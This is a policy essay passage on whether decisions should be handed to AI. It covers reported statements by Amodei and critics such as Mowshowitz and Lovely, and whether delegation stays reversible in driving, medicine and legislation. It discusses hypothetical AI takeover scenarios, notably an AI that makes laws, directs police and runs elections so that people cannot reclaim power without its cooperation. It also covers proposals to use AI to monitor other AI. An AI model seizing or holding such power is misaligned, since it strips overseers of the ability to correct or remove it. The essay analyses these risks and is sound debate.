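Mills also drew on Amodei's public statements. In a February interview, Amodei told the New York Times that people would "really want to turn it over" to AI where lives or safety were at stake. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research and give orders to humans, and he described a possible economy in which AI distributed resources according to what it thought worth rewarding in people. He has also said that in many cases people will need to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions than AI. An old Anthropic slide that came out in a lawsuit described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

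Amodei answered the same day. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to say he wanted this, and as writing that neither efficiency nor security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports him saying that Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a particular task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. Axios stood by its report.

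Williams doubts the denial, arguing that support for handover can reasonably be inferred from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The Straits Times noted that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) instead objects that Amodei and his competitors went ahead without asking the public whether to build machines meant to replace human labour. He thinks a truly democratic process would begin with that question.

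On the other side, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Being Against Handoverism* that the denial matches everything else he knows Amodei has said publicly. Mowshowitz dates the slide to 2023 and doubts it had full corporate approval.

The report and the denial could both be true, because the report concerns some of the company's employees and the denial concerns what its chief executive believes. Amodei's remark about life-critical cases is compatible with his denial, since a person can want AI to drive ambulances without wanting it to govern. His picture of an AI that distributes resources is harder to separate from governing, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But he offered it as one possibility and added that the AI's standards could come from human values, so it is weak evidence that he wants a handover. Lovely's objection would stand even if Amodei's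 denial was sincere.

### Delegation that people can take back

Amodei's distinction between handing AI a task and handing it government is useful, but enough tasks together can amount to government. It also matters whether people can take the tasks back. They can if they would notice a problem, have the right to end the delegation, can enforce that right, and have another way to get the work done.

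Supporters of handing over decisions prefer the example of self-driving cars. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some region and automated cars would kill 100. Insisting on human drivers would cause 900 more deaths a year, which is a strong reason to let the cars drive. People would still choose their destinations, and their representatives would still set the speed limits. If the cars turned out to be dangerous, the deaths would show up in public statistics and the government could withdraw the cars' licences. Withdrawing them would become more disruptive over time. After 30 years, few people might know how to drive, and a ban could leave whole towns without transport until enough people learned.

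The example also differs from most political decisions because nearly everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better. No similar figure shows that one country's balance between freedom and equality is safer than another's.

Medical decisions depend on both facts and values. Suppose one operation gives a patient a 90% chance of living five more years but would leave her unable to speak, while another treatment gives her an 80% chance of living that long and spares her voice. An AI may estimate these chances better than any doctor, but which treatment is better for her depends on how much she values her voice. She can let the AI choose and still take the decision back at any time before the operation. Afterwards she can't undo the result, but she can still end the delegation by refusing to let the AI make the next decision.

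A hospital can take decisions back from an AI only if it has doctors who can make them. The colonoscopy studies leave it unclear how quickly experienced doctors lose their skills, but a hospital that stopped training new doctors would eventually have none. Allocating scarce organs is closer to politics, since the AI would be choosing between patients who each have a claim, and those who were turned down could not simply ask for a different doctor.

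Legislation is the hardest case. If an AI drafts bills and an elected parliament votes on them, parliament can dismiss the AI at any time. The AI's control over the agenda could still make that power of little use, because members would rarely see the bills it chose not to draft. If the AI makes the laws itself and also directs the police and runs the elections, people can't take power back without its cooperation.

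A time limit would not necessarily help, because it works only if somebody other than those in power can enforce it. In 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it for four years. By the time the act was due to expire, the Nazis had banned every other party, and a parliament of their own supporters renewed it.

A benevolent AI might hand power back if people asked. Zhou hopes that if someone gives a machine the pen that writes humanity's story, it will remember people's objections and "hand the pen right back". Under Alexander's fifth version, this would depend entirely on the AI's goodwill, and people could govern themselves only for as long as it agreed.

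### Whether human control can last

Staying able to take decisions back from an AI costs money. Suppose two companies use the same AI, and one also spends $15 million a year on staff who could take over if the AI failed. The other company can charge less in every year without a failure, and it may win the market before the first one. Countries competing for military or economic advantage would face the same pressure. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon", quoted by Mowshowitz, says that opposing the transfer of decisions to AI is easy in principle, but that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to it whatever their original goals were.

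Mowshowitz opposes handing decisions to AI, but he concludes that every other plan he knows is either worse or likely to fall apart, except for not building superintelligence. He thinks most AI companies know that people don't want a handover. In his view, the companies have no better idea and talk about democracy in the hope that someone, perhaps a wiser AI, will find one.

One proposal, by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, aims to keep people in control by using AI to monitor other AI and by keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. Mowshowitz praises the proposal but points out that it needs a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce. Ball would rather divide power, as the American founders tried to do, so that no person, company or small group can dominate the rest. His plan is also unfinished, and he admits that competition could defeat it.

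Mowshowitz's challenge is serious, because anyone who says that people should stay in charge needs to explain how they would. But the lack of a stable alternative would not make handover safe or legitimate. The same competition could make a handover unstable, since two countries might give control to two different AIs that would then compete. A critic can also fully accept his conclusion and oppose building superintelligence, at least until somebody has a better plan. Teslo has met people in San Francisco who want some outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop by themselves.

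AI companies have already begun to delegate AI development to AI. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic stated when it listed its shares that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September and that each new version speeds up work on the next. Amodei says he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models entirely by itself, but he has not said where the limit should be. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants companies to report to the government how much of this work they have automated, so that officials can track the delegation while people can still reverse it.
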